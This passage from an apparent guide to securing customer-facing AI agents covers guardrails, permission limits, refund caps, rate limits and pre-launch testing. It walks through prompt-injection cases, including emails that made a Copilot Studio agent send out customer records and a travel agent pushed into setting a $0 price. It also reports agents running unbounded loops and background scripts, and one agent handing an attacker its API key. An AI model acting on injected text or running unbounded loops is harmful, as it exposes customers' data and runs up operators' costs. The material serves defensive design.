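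The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, yet none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards were removed or never built for the sake of speed and edginess, a harsher explanation than the companies' own. The published record doesn't establish what the companies intended, but it does show that they released the editing button before they had assessed the privacy risks of the tool behind it.

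### A front desk in three languages

Public agents also work in physical places, where the limits of acceptable speech are less obvious. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. It answers visitors in Mandarin, Cantonese or English, and other people in the lobby may hear its voice or read its subtitles. Meng defines three boundaries that its answers should not cross:

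- **Policy:** it should not take sides on sensitive public issues.
- **Service:** it should not make promises or guarantees that the institution has not authorised.
- **Public broadcast:** it should not say anything inflammatory, misleading or otherwise unsuitable for a public room.

A harm classifier might allow an answer that is inappropriate only because of who gives it. For example, a political opinion can be acceptable from a private person but embarrassing from a bank.

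In April 2026, Meng put 27 questions to the receptionist in all three languages, and an automatic judge scored each of the 81 answers out of 24. The average was 23.15, but the score differed between languages for 14 of the questions, and by at least three points for five of them. The largest gap was between 24 in English and 15 in Cantonese. No language was always the worst, so an operator couldn't fix the problem by checking one language more strictly.

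The judge was unreliable too. It gave an overall rating of "excellent" to the answers that scored 15 and 17. It also gave all 81 answers full marks for consistency between languages, because it saw only one answer at a time.

This was a small pilot by one author at a technology company, and human reviewers had not confirmed that the low-scoring answers were bad. Some of the gaps may also be chance variation between runs. The total score can hide a failure on one quality, because it adds up eight qualities worth three points each. An answer could get zero for expressing a personal opinion and still score 21, above the pilot's threshold of 20 for a low score. A filter for an agent in a lobby should block any answer that crosses even one boundary, however good the rest of it is.

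### When the tool call has already run

Checking an agent's reply can come too late if the agent also takes actions. In the kettle case, the model requests the refund, the shop's code pays it, and then the model writes its reply. If a filter blocks that reply, the customer sees an error message but still gets the money. An honest customer might then ask again, and the shop could pay twice unless the refund tool checks for earlier payments.

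An agent can also send harmful text through a tool call instead of a chat reply, as when an impostor got the agent Ash to email an accusation to its contacts. The operator therefore needs to apply its output checks to emails, public posts and anything else the agent sends, before the code executes the tool call.

Output moderation can catch a harmful email because the harm is in its wording. A refund request contains only an order number and an amount, and it looks the same whether or not the customer is entitled to the money. To stop improper refunds, the operator needs to limit the refunds an agent can issue or have a person approve them first.

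## What should a public agent be unable to do?

In early 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity got a customer-service agent to email them records from a customer database. The agent was their replica of one the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making agents. Microsoft had shown McKinsey's agent as an example on its YouTube channel. The replica read emails, looked up missing customer details and forwarded each request to the right member of staff.

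Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes how the researchers first emailed the agent and got it to name its files and tools, then to send them one of those files in full. Another email produced dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one message, and nobody had to click or approve anything. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the records came from a test version of Salesforce, a customer database, so no real customers were affected.

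Microsoft issued a fix two months after Zenity's report and paid an $8,000 bounty. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that blocked the researchers' messages, and Zenity expects other wordings to get through. Zenity sells protection for such agents, so it benefits from that view, but the weaknesses of input screening support its prediction.

A screen also doesn't limit what the agent can do. This agent only needed to read one customer's record at a time and write to colleagues, but it could read any record and write to anyone. If its email tool had been able to send only to staff addresses, the same attack would have sent the records to an employee. Zenity advises operators to specify which addresses can trigger an agent, but a support desk has to accept email from strangers.

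*Pwn the Enterprise*, by Zenity's Michael Bargury, reports finding more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell describes them all as open to similar attacks, but Bargury claims only to have found them, so nobody knows how many would leak data.

### Limits on topics, data and actions

Operators usually use a topic filter to limit what an agent talks about. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a furniture shop whose filter classifies each message as a whole. A customer could get an unrelated request through by adding it to a question about sofas.

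A data limit restricts which records the agent's tools can return, and an action limit restricts what the agent can change, buy or send. Ordinary code can enforce both, because it only has to compare things like account numbers, email addresses and amounts. When a topic limit fails, the operator may be embarrassed or pay for the agent to help someone with programming. The Copilot Studio replica stayed on the subject of customer records, so a topic limit would have done little to protect it.

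The usual principle for these limits is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. The limits need to be detailed. In December 2025 the security company Tenable tested a travel agent whose tool for updating bookings could also change the price, and got the agent to cut a price from $1,000 to $0. If the tool had accepted only a new date or number of travellers, the model would have had no price field to fill in.

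Many operators write such limits in the system prompt instead, where they influence the model but can't block a tool call. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks by the company's own testers. This was the protection they met most often, sometimes combined with a second model acting as a judge. They regularly got past it by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging a fault, or by building up to a request over many messages.

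Controls outside the model worked better. When the network allowed outgoing connections only to approved addresses, the testers' attacks were slower and less reliable. They could still get passwords through the chat if the agent had access to them, so NVIDIA also recommends keeping passwords out of the agent's reach. NVIDIA gives no success rates, and several of the agents served employees rather than the public.

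### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some permissions are much more dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The Copilot Studio replica could do all three. Removing any one of these abilities would have prevented the theft, because the agent would not have read the attacker's instructions, would have had no private data to steal, or would have had no way to send the data out.

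Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea to agents that change things. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- It processes input that the operator can't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the wider rule because the trifecta covers only data theft.

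A public agent always has the first property, because its users are strangers. The operator therefore has to choose between giving it access to private data and letting it take actions. The kettle shop's agent needs order records to trace parcels and the payment system to issue refunds, so it has all three properties and needs a further check.

Meta's example of a public agent is a travel assistant that reads the web and can access the user's private information. It has to ask for confirmation before every booking or payment, and it can't visit web addresses it has made up. These limits protect a traveller from a hotel page with hidden instructions to book the most expensive suite, but they wouldn't protect a shop from a dishonest customer.

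Attaching the signed-in account to every tool call keeps a customer from getting at anyone else's orders. The customer's own data is still at risk if the agent can read private data, reads text written by strangers, and can send data out. A stranger could then post a review containing instructions that get the agent to send the customer's data to someone else.

Both rules miss some of the harms that public agents have caused.

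| Harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| An agent emails customer records to a stranger | Covered | Covered |
| A travel agent changes a price to $0 | Not covered, because nobody steals data | Covered |
| A shop's agent refunds a customer who lied | Not covered | Covered, but only if someone other than the customer approves the refund |
| Tay posts racist messages | Not covered | Not covered, because Tay had no private data or sensitive systems |
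| Air Canada's chatbot gives a wrong rule about fares | Not covered | Not covered |

Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't deal with misinformation, spam or an agent's own mistakes, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. An operator can use the rule to find dangerous combinations, but an agent that satisfies it may still be unsafe to release.

### Fixed menus of actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that aim to stop untrusted text from triggering any harmful action after an agent has read it, even if the text fools the model.

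The most restrictive design is a fixed menu. The model reads the customer's message, picks an action that the operator has written in advance, and fills in any blanks, such as an order number. Ordinary code carries out the action and shows the customer the result without passing it back to the model. For example, the agent can fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the settings page for a password or payment details.

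A planted review can't influence a model that never reads it. A customer can still persuade the model to choose the wrong action, but the damage can't exceed that of the most harmful action on the menu. The drawback is that the agent can't help with anything its designers didn't foresee or use the result of one action to choose the next.

Another design deletes the customer's message before the reply is written. If someone asks a car dealer's agent for a quote and tries to persuade it to give a huge discount, the model turns the message into a database search, the software deletes the message, and a model writes the reply from the search results. The search has to follow a strict format, or it could still contain the customer's instructions. Under this design, the model writing the Chevrolet dealership's reply would have seen the listed price but not Bakke's instruction to agree with everything.

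### Planning before reading

For requests that take several steps, a plan-then-execute design has the model write a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text, and the software runs only the calls on that list. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the plan fixed. If the model could revise its plan after reading a hostile document, the attacker would have another chance to add a step.

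Suppose Priya asks the shop's agent to email her a summary of a kettle's reviews. The plan is to fetch the reviews, summarise them and send the summary to her registered address. A hostile review can't make the agent change her delivery address, because the plan contains no such step, but it can still distort the summary.

The protection is weaker if the planned tools are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that plans only to search for files and move them. An attacker could use those two tools to find confidential files and move them to a public folder.

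### Separating the reader from the actor

Willison's dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It works like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use.
2. When a step depends on untrusted text, the software gives that text to a second model, which has no tools.
3. The software stores the second model's answer under a label, and the planning model sees only the label.
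4. If the plan passes the answer to a tool, the software replaces the label with the actual answer just before the tool runs.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this design formally. An injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan will then use. In one of the paper's examples, the reading model copies private notes into a reply that the plan then sends.

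An operator can reduce this risk by restricting the form of the answers. When Priya asks whether a kettle copes with hard water, the software could give each of the forty reviews to a separate copy of the reading model. Each copy could answer only "yes", "no" or "not mentioned", and ordinary code would count the answers. A hostile review could affect only its own answer. Someone who posted twenty fake reviews could still swing the result. Priya would also miss useful details, such as a reviewer's advice on removing limescale.

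### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planning model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, tags the data with information such as where a value came from and who may see it. The tags carry over to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's policies, which are also written in code.

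Suppose Priya asks the shop's agent to email her receipt to a repair firm, using the contact address on the firm's website. An attacker has altered the page, so the reading model extracts the attacker's address. In the dual LLM design, the agent would send the receipt there. CaMeL tags the receipt as Priya's private data and the address as coming from a website. If the shop has a policy that forbids sending private data to an address found on a website, the interpreter would block the email.

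This policy would also block the email if the page were genuine. The tag shows where the address came from, but not whether it is correct. The software could ask Priya to confirm the address, which is reasonable because the data belongs to her.

Tags can also miss information that leaks through a program's choices. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe a program that changes a value only if an account balance is below a threshold. If the balance is above it, the program skips the change and CaMeL leaves the value marked as public, so anyone who sees the value learns something about the balance. They also found that CaMeL could leak a secret one bit at a time through repeated retries.

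Protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the applicant database telling the system to email the details to an outsider as well. The coordinating agent included the database text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent both emails. The researchers prevented this by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

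### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested such multi-agent systems with five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. Most of this reduction came from the older models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, with 949 attempts per model. The attacks did not adapt to the models, so GPT-5.5 could still be vulnerable to new ones.

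On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when a tool returns something unexpected, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program.

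The researchers ran CaMeL without policies on how data may be used. Garby and colleagues used sixteen banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark to measure the effect of adding such policies. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which tracks data throughout but lets the planning model approve some uses of untrusted data in advance.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
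|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

With GPT-5.2, the policies prevented at most one successful attack but stopped the agent from completing almost half the tasks it could complete without them. Planning in advance had already prevented most attacks, because in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include. The completion rates are imprecise because there were only sixteen tasks, each run three times. Policies may also help more against attackers who adapt, and in Choi and colleagues' study of altered data, only CaMeL's strictest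 mode stopped every attack.

In two of the successful attacks on CaMeL without policies, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program that would carry out almost any instruction in the file, so the attacker only had to edit the file. Similarly, in both attacks that beat Randori, the user had asked it to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't solve this problem, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

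CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026). A customer on the phone would notice the delay more than someone waiting for an email.

The biggest limitation of CaMeL and the other planning designs for a public agent is that they treat the user's request as trustworthy. They can protect Priya from a hostile reviewer, but if a customer lies to get a refund, the planning model will plan the refund.

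### A refund agent, from request to payment

Suppose a meal-delivery company wants an agent to handle complaints about missing or spoiled food. The agent can't inspect the food, so some customers will lie successfully. The company can still decide how much a customer can gain by lying.

| Decision | Broad design | Narrow design |
|---|---|---|
| Which orders can the agent read? | Any order whose number it supplies | Orders on the signed-in customer's account |
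| Who receives the refund? | Any card or account the model names | The card that paid for the order |
| How much can it refund? | Whatever amount the model writes | The recorded price of the missing items, up to $25 an order |
| How does it use the courier's note? | The model with the refund tool reads it | A model without tools classifies it as "delivered", "problem" or "unclear" |
| Can it offer credit or vouchers? | Yes, through separate tools | Yes, but they count towards the same limits |

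In the narrow design, the model can talk to the customer, identify the order and the missing items, and request a refund. The refund program then checks that the order belongs to the customer, that the customer has paid for the items and that the company has not already refunded them.

The program also enforces a cap of $25 an order and $2,000 a day. Let x be the total refunded on this order if the program pays the new request, r the amount of the new request, and R the total the agent has already paid out that day. The program pays only if

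x ≤ 25 and R + r ≤ 2,000

Otherwise, it sends the request to a member of staff. No payment can take the day's total above $2,000, so the company can't lose more than that in a day through the agent's refunds, whatever anyone persuades the model to believe. Reaching that total would take refunds on at least 80 orders. With only the $25 limit on each order, 10,000 fraudulent claims could cost $250,000.

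Honest refunds count towards the total too. If honest customers receive $600 on a given day, dishonest ones can get at most $1,400.

The program has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, two $20 requests could arrive together when the total is $1,980. Each would pass the check on its own, and the company would pay out $2,020. Every form of compensation also has to count towards the cap, including credit and vouchers. When Claudius gave fewer discounts in Project Vend, its refunds and store credits rose.

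The cap limits the loss but doesn't detect fraud. Losses of $2,000 a day would add up to $730,000 in a year, so the company still needs to look for customers who claim too often.

### When a person should approve

A person can judge things that a simple rule can't, such as a photograph of a spilled meal or an unusual but believable story. Waiting for approval also gives people time to notice a problem. At Andon Labs, a person had to approve purchases, which prevented the sale of MacBooks for $5 each.

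The security company Capsule used a public web form to get an agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product to email out customer data, and found no limit on how much data the agent would send. Claw Times reports that Salesforce has since made human confirmation the default when agents act by email.

Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the agent, such as the order, the customer's earlier claims and any photographs. If they see only the agent's summary, they may approve a refund because the customer has misled the agent. Even then, some attacks are hard to spot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email can carry stolen data in invisible characters.

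Volume is a bigger problem, as it is with alarms from an input screen. If 600 customers a day ask the meal company for refunds and a proper review takes four minutes, reviewing every request would take 40 hours. If 5% of the requests exceed the $25 limit, reviewing only those would take two hours.

Approval also becomes less reliable when it becomes a habit. If 98% of requests are honest, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 98% of the time and may rarely hear about the mistakes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. The Frontier Model Forum worries that approvals people click through create an "illusion of oversight". Neither gives an error rate, but an operator can measure its reviewers' error rate by adding a few known fraudulent requests and counting how many they approve.

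Human approval is therefore most useful for rare actions that are expensive or irreversible. Code can handle small refunds, because a mistaken refund costs less than paying someone to check it.

### A capable agent or a narrow one

Operators have good reasons to want a capable agent. A customer whose dinner went to an old address may need someone to check the order, contact the courier and arrange another delivery. If the agent has no suitable action available, the customer has to wait for a person. Someone like the caller who struggled to leave a message with a New York pharmacy may never reach a person.

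The case for a narrow agent is that nobody can yet guarantee how a capable one will respond to hostile text. In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depended on the current kind of language model. Models have since become much better at resisting prompt injection, which strengthens the argument for giving them more freedom in how they handle text. It does little to justify letting them issue larger refunds, because a model that ignores every injected instruction can still grant a refund based on a customer's lie.

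An operator can often let an agent discuss many topics while allowing it few actions. The meal company's agent could discuss ingredients, delivery areas and recipes without access to customer accounts. A separate agent could handle refunds without reading restaurant reviews. The operator can also change permissions during a task. Meta suggests letting an agent browse the web first, then removing its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal data.

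If the meal company can afford to lose $2,000 a day, it doesn't need to know exactly how persuadable the model is. It can work out the worst case for any new tool in the same way before adding it.

Some actions, such as deleting a customer's account or replacing its registered email address, do all their harm in a single call. No cap can make that damage small, so the agent should have no tool for these actions. The customer can take them on a page outside the chat, as with a password reset.

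## What do rate limits and spending caps prevent?

The meal company's $2,000 daily cap limits how much its agent can pay out in refunds, but not what the agent costs to run or how often a stranger can try to fool it.

Operators limit use to keep the service up when too many requests arrive at once, control costs, slow down people who keep trying attacks, and stop strangers from using a company's chatbot as free general-purpose AI. These goals can conflict. A monthly spending cap limits the bill, but someone who uses up the budget on the second of the month can leave the company without an agent for four weeks.

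### The token bucket

The usual way to limit a rate is an algorithm called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to make a request, not the pieces of text that a language model processes. The bucket holds at most B permits, and software refills it at a steady rate r. Each request uses one permit. When the bucket is empty, the software refuses new requests or makes them wait.

In a period of length T, a user can spend the permits already in the bucket, at most B, and those added during the period, at most rT. The number of requests is therefore at most

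B + rT

Suppose the kettle shop gives each account a bucket of 10 permits and adds two a minute. Each message uses one permit. A customer can send ten short messages in a row, but no account can send more than 10 + 2 × 60 = 130 messages in an hour. A simple counter that allowed 12 messages a minute and reset on the minute would be easier to abuse, because a script could send 12 just before the reset and 12 just after.

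Over long periods, the refill rate matters far more than the size of the bucket. This bucket allows 2,890 messages a day, far more than any customer needs. The shop could add a second, slower bucket of 40 permits that refills at 40 a day, which would allow at most 80 messages in any 24 hours.

Token buckets can limit the amount of text as well as the number of requests. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company uses them on its API, with separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. The lowest standard limits for Claude Sonnet 5 are 1,000 requests, two million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. These limits apply to the operator's whole organisation, so one customer's heavy use can exhaust the allowance for all the others. The operator has to set limits for individual customers itself.

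### One message, hundreds of tool calls

Counting messages is enough to limit usage of a chatbot that writes one reply per message. But an agent may make many tool calls before it replies, and the model's output usually determines when it stops.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on hosted business agents whose customers pay a subscription and can connect their own tools. In one test, a request that normally took five tool calls took 200 in all three attempts. The agent had finished its task but kept going until it reached the test's 200-step limit. Its work passed the benchmark's checks, so an operator that looked only at results would not have noticed the attack. A shop that doesn't let customers add tools is safe from this attack, but its agent can still get stuck repeating a step.

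The cost can grow faster than the number of calls, because each call to the model usually includes the conversation so far. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the model starts with P tokens of input and each tool result adds T tokens, the total input over N calls is

N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

With P = 2,000 and T = 500, five calls use 15,000 input tokens and 200 calls use 10.35 million, so 40 times as many calls use 690 times as much input. The bill grows less steeply if the provider charges less for text it has recently processed, as Anthropic does.

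Zhang and colleagues also measured the cost of sessions in which an attacker controlled what a tool returned. At list prices, the most expensive of 69 attack sessions cost $3.40, while the most expensive of nine sessions without an attack cost 2.5 cents. Each session began with a single request, so if every message cost as much as the most expensive attack session, the 130 messages an hour that the kettle shop allows one account would cost the shop more than $440 an hour. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used tool calls to raise the cost of a single query by up to 658 times.

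### Slow loops and a full mail server

Some waste is too slow for a rate limit to catch. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, describes a two-week trial in which researchers tried to break a group of agents. Someone told two of the agents, Ash and Flux, to answer whatever the other posted, though that person owned neither of them. The agents began designing a system for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. Their conversation ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is under 300 tokens an hour, less than one honest customer might use in a short chat.

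The 200-call run in the example above would use about 170 times as many tokens as this loop did. But the loop had no stopping condition. The operator could have added one by limiting the running time or the number of turns since a person last wrote.

A limit on model tokens would also not have covered part of what Ash did in another test. When a researcher asked it to watch a file, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. Such scripts can run on the server without calling the model. But when asked to check for changed files until there were no more changes, Ash stopped by itself after about three minutes.

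The storage case took even fewer messages. A researcher emailed attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after about ten. She had also asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, so each kept a file about her that grew every time she wrote. The agents did not warn the owner about the storage they were using. Only a very strict message limit would have stopped ten emails, but limits on attachment size and on the storage each sender can fill would have worked.

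### What to count

Each kind of limit misses something, so an operator usually needs several.

| Limit on | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Floods of requests and scripts that keep retrying | One message that starts 200 tool calls |
| Model tokens | Very long inputs, replies and histories | Background scripts, stored files and charges for outside tools |
| Tool calls | An agent that keeps repeating a step | A few calls that return enormous results |
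| Money | Any mixture of costs that the software can price immediately | Costs that appear late or have no price, such as a full disk |
| Running time | Slow loops | A short burst of expensive calls |

A limit set in money is the best single way to control the bill because it covers long inputs, long replies and paid tools, but the software still has to check it during the task. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the software adds up the cost after each model call and refuses the next one once the total passes the limit, so the last call can go slightly over. With a limit of 10 cents, the largest overshoot in seven constructed attacks was half a cent.

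Tight limits also interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested a cap of five consecutive rounds of tool calls on 60 legitimate workflows, and it stopped all of them because they needed eight to twelve steps. When they applied the cap only if the conversation's history was growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of the 60, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The 10-cent limit, which they left unchanged, cut off seven of the workflows.

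In a separate test of 24 tasks, the agent finished 13 under a fixed budget of 10 cents. It finished 22 when the budget could rise to 13 and then 16 cents after software had confirmed progress. The fixed budget interrupted nine tasks, each with nine of its ten steps complete, wasting the money already spent on them. The agent had more to spend under the flexible budget, so the comparison doesn't show that checking progress helped. But it does show that a limit only a few cents too low can stop many tasks just before they finish. An operator can reduce this risk by measuring what its longest legitimate tasks cost before choosing a limit.

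Operators can't assume their suppliers have set these limits. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of 95 public projects that connect tools to agents. Only 17 had any of the safeguards they looked for, and only one limited cost. When they reported the problem to the maintainers of a widely used toolkit, they were told that the application running the agent was responsible for controlling what goes back to the model.

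### Runaway bills

The largest losses reported in 2026 came from stolen API keys, which are secret codes that let software use a paid service at the key owner's expense.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how one of its researchers put agents on a personal server behind a login page in March. A flaw in the app silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR didn't notice the extra use because its own experiments often produced heavy traffic and strange error messages. It also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

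A small company with three developers in Mexico normally spent $180 a month on Google's cloud services. In February 2026, someone used its stolen Gemini API key to run up $82,000 in charges in two days, according to the developers' account in Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

Limits in the operator's own software can't stop a thief who sends requests straight to the model's provider. The cap has to be in the provider's system and act quickly. Google Cloud now offers a preview of caps that automatically halt a project's use when it reaches its budget, together with a daily check for unusual costs. At the rate the Mexican developers' bill was rising, a one-day delay in a warning would have added about $41,000.

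A spending cap can also fail. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user reports that a research agent ran for more than 92 hours after displaying an error and went €138 over an €8 cap. This is one customer's account of a billing dispute, but such a delay in enforcing a cap is plausible wherever a provider adds up charges only after a task ends.

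Microsoft, which built a system called TokenOps to track the cost of each agent run, points out that even a working monthly cap can't stop a single runaway run, and that the bill doesn't show which run was responsible. A $40 loop, for example, would be hard to notice in a $5,000 monthly bill.

When runaway use exhausts the month's budget, the resulting shutdown can do as much harm as the bill. Anthropic's smallest standard plan caps spending at $500 a month. An operator who reaches the cap loses service until the first of the next month unless they obtain a higher limit. An attacker can therefore take the agent offline even if they can't make the operator pay more than $500. Setting a smaller budget for each account reduces this risk. At 50 cents a day, one account would need 1,000 days to spend $500, though an attacker with 1,000 accounts could still spend it in a day.

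### Free AI from a lunch order

Gizmodo reports that Rob Dezendorf connected Chipotle's support agent to a coding tool, and that more than 800 people bookmarked the project. His guide to copying it named Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia as further targets. Programmers would otherwise have paid for tools such as Claude Code, which started at $20 a month.

There is little sign that this cost Chipotle much, and a law professor Gizmodo consulted thought it did not meaningfully affect the company's costs. A shop that pays for every token of a leading model would spend more. Brejlová reports that in Prague, Chema Alonso used a comics shop's chatbot for programming help, a biscuit recipe and a science-fiction story, and showed how to offer its capacity to other people. A filter that only blocked code would have let the recipe and the story through.

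Limits on each account work well when a free-rider sends everyone's requests through one account, because the traffic soon exceeds what any customer would need. They work less well when each person runs a copy of the tool at home, since no single user stands out. In that case the shop can limit the length of replies and conversations to what its own business requires. Ordering lunch takes a few short replies, while a programming session can take many thousands of tokens. A free-rider could split the work into small pieces, but the service would then be much less convenient.

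### The price of a new identity

A limit on attempts reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, but only if the attacker can't start again with another account. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each account can make 50 attempts in total. By the earlier exposure formula, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker gets 50,000 attempts, so at least one success is practically certain and the expected number is 50.

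The limit has to apply to the total number of attempts as well as the rate. At 50 attempts a day, an attacker with a single account can make 1,500 in a month, with a 78% chance that at least one succeeds. Limiting only the rate gives the operator more time to notice the attacker but doesn't stop them.

New identities are cheap. Many services check new users by sending a code to a phone number, and there is a market in numbers that pass this check. A study summarised by the University of Cambridge tracked prices in this market for the year to July 2025. If an identity costs c and allows m attempts, each with probability p of success, the average cost of one success is c/(mp). With m = 50 and p = 0.1%, an attacker needs 20 identities on average for each success.

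| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | 1,000 identities | Identities for one expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 | $2.00 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 | $5.20 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 | $64.80 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 | $98.60 |

If a successful attack yields a $25 refund, it is profitable with British or American phone numbers but not with Australian or Japanese ones. If a shop accepts numbers from any country, attackers can use the cheapest. The last column is only a rough guide, because it uses average prices for fake accounts on online platforms and leaves out attackers' other costs. Still, the protection from a limit on attempts depends on how much a new account costs. Halving the attempts allowed raises the attacker's costs as much as doubling the price of an account.

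People already open extra accounts on a large scale to get free AI. *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free* (Singh, 2026) reports Stripe's figure that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies are linked to people abusing multiple accounts. Singh is a regional head at Stripe, a payments company that sells tools for detecting this abuse. The figure covers AI companies rather than shops with a support agent.

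An operator can tie its limits to something that costs more to get than a phone number. The kettle shop could accept refund requests only from accounts with a paid and delivered order, and count attempts per order. It could still let people without an account ask about opening hours and products, where an attacker would gain little by succeeding. A daily refund cap like the meal company's also holds no matter how many accounts an attacker opens.

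### Honest people who hit the limit

Many websites limit each internet address instead of each account, because a visitor has an address before logging in. But internet providers often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address, because the older and still common type of address is scarce. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

*One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, studied shared IP addresses in the traffic of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Websites applied rate limits to shared addresses three times as often as to others, although the shared addresses did not send more automated traffic. The median share of requests that looked automated was 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for the rest, and the mean was lower for shared addresses, at 7% compared with 13.1%. Internet providers in much of Africa and in Central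 and Southeast Asia rely most on shared addresses, so a limit that seems neutral affects people there most.

If 500 people share an address and each sends one message in an hour, a limit of 130 messages per hour per address will block 370 of them. An attacker with 1,000 bought accounts can avoid the limit by spreading requests over many addresses, but a family on a shared mobile connection can't choose its address. Address limits therefore work best when they are loose and used mainly against floods, with stricter limits on accounts.

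Making identities expensive has a similar drawback. Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules, which honest customers face too. Someone without a phone or ID may not be able to reach the agent at all.

Heavy users can also be honest. A small hotel that bought 40 kettles might send 120 messages to trace them all. The shop's bucket holds 10 permits and refills at two a minute, so this would take at least 55 minutes, and the slower daily bucket would stop the hotel before it finished. The shop could raise the limits for accounts with a long record of paid orders, as Anthropic does for organisations with a history of use.

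Operators also need to decide what happens when a limit is reached. Cloudflare lets companies switch to a fallback model after they reach a spending limit, instead of blocking requests. A cheaper model can still tell a customer where a parcel is, but it may be easier to manipulate, so the operator should test it separately and may want to stop it from paying refunds. If the agent has to stop altogether, it can tell the customer when to try again and how to reach a person. For the hotel, a tool that looked up all 40 orders at once would be even better.

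## How can an operator test an agent before launch and watch it afterwards?

The operator has to test the whole agent, because the developer's published results for the model won't reveal faults in the code around it. For example, an operator might cap its agent's refunds and discover, after a week of losses, that vouchers don't count towards the cap.

### From the worst outcome to full release

For the kettle shop, the work could run in this order:

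1. The shop lists the worst outcomes, such as a stranger reading a customer's address, and the tools that could cause each one.
2. People try to cause each outcome on a copy of the agent that serves invented customers. Automated attackers then try thousands of variations.
3. The shop releases the agent to a small share of its customers with limited permissions. For example, the agent can look up orders but only draft refunds, which staff then pay.
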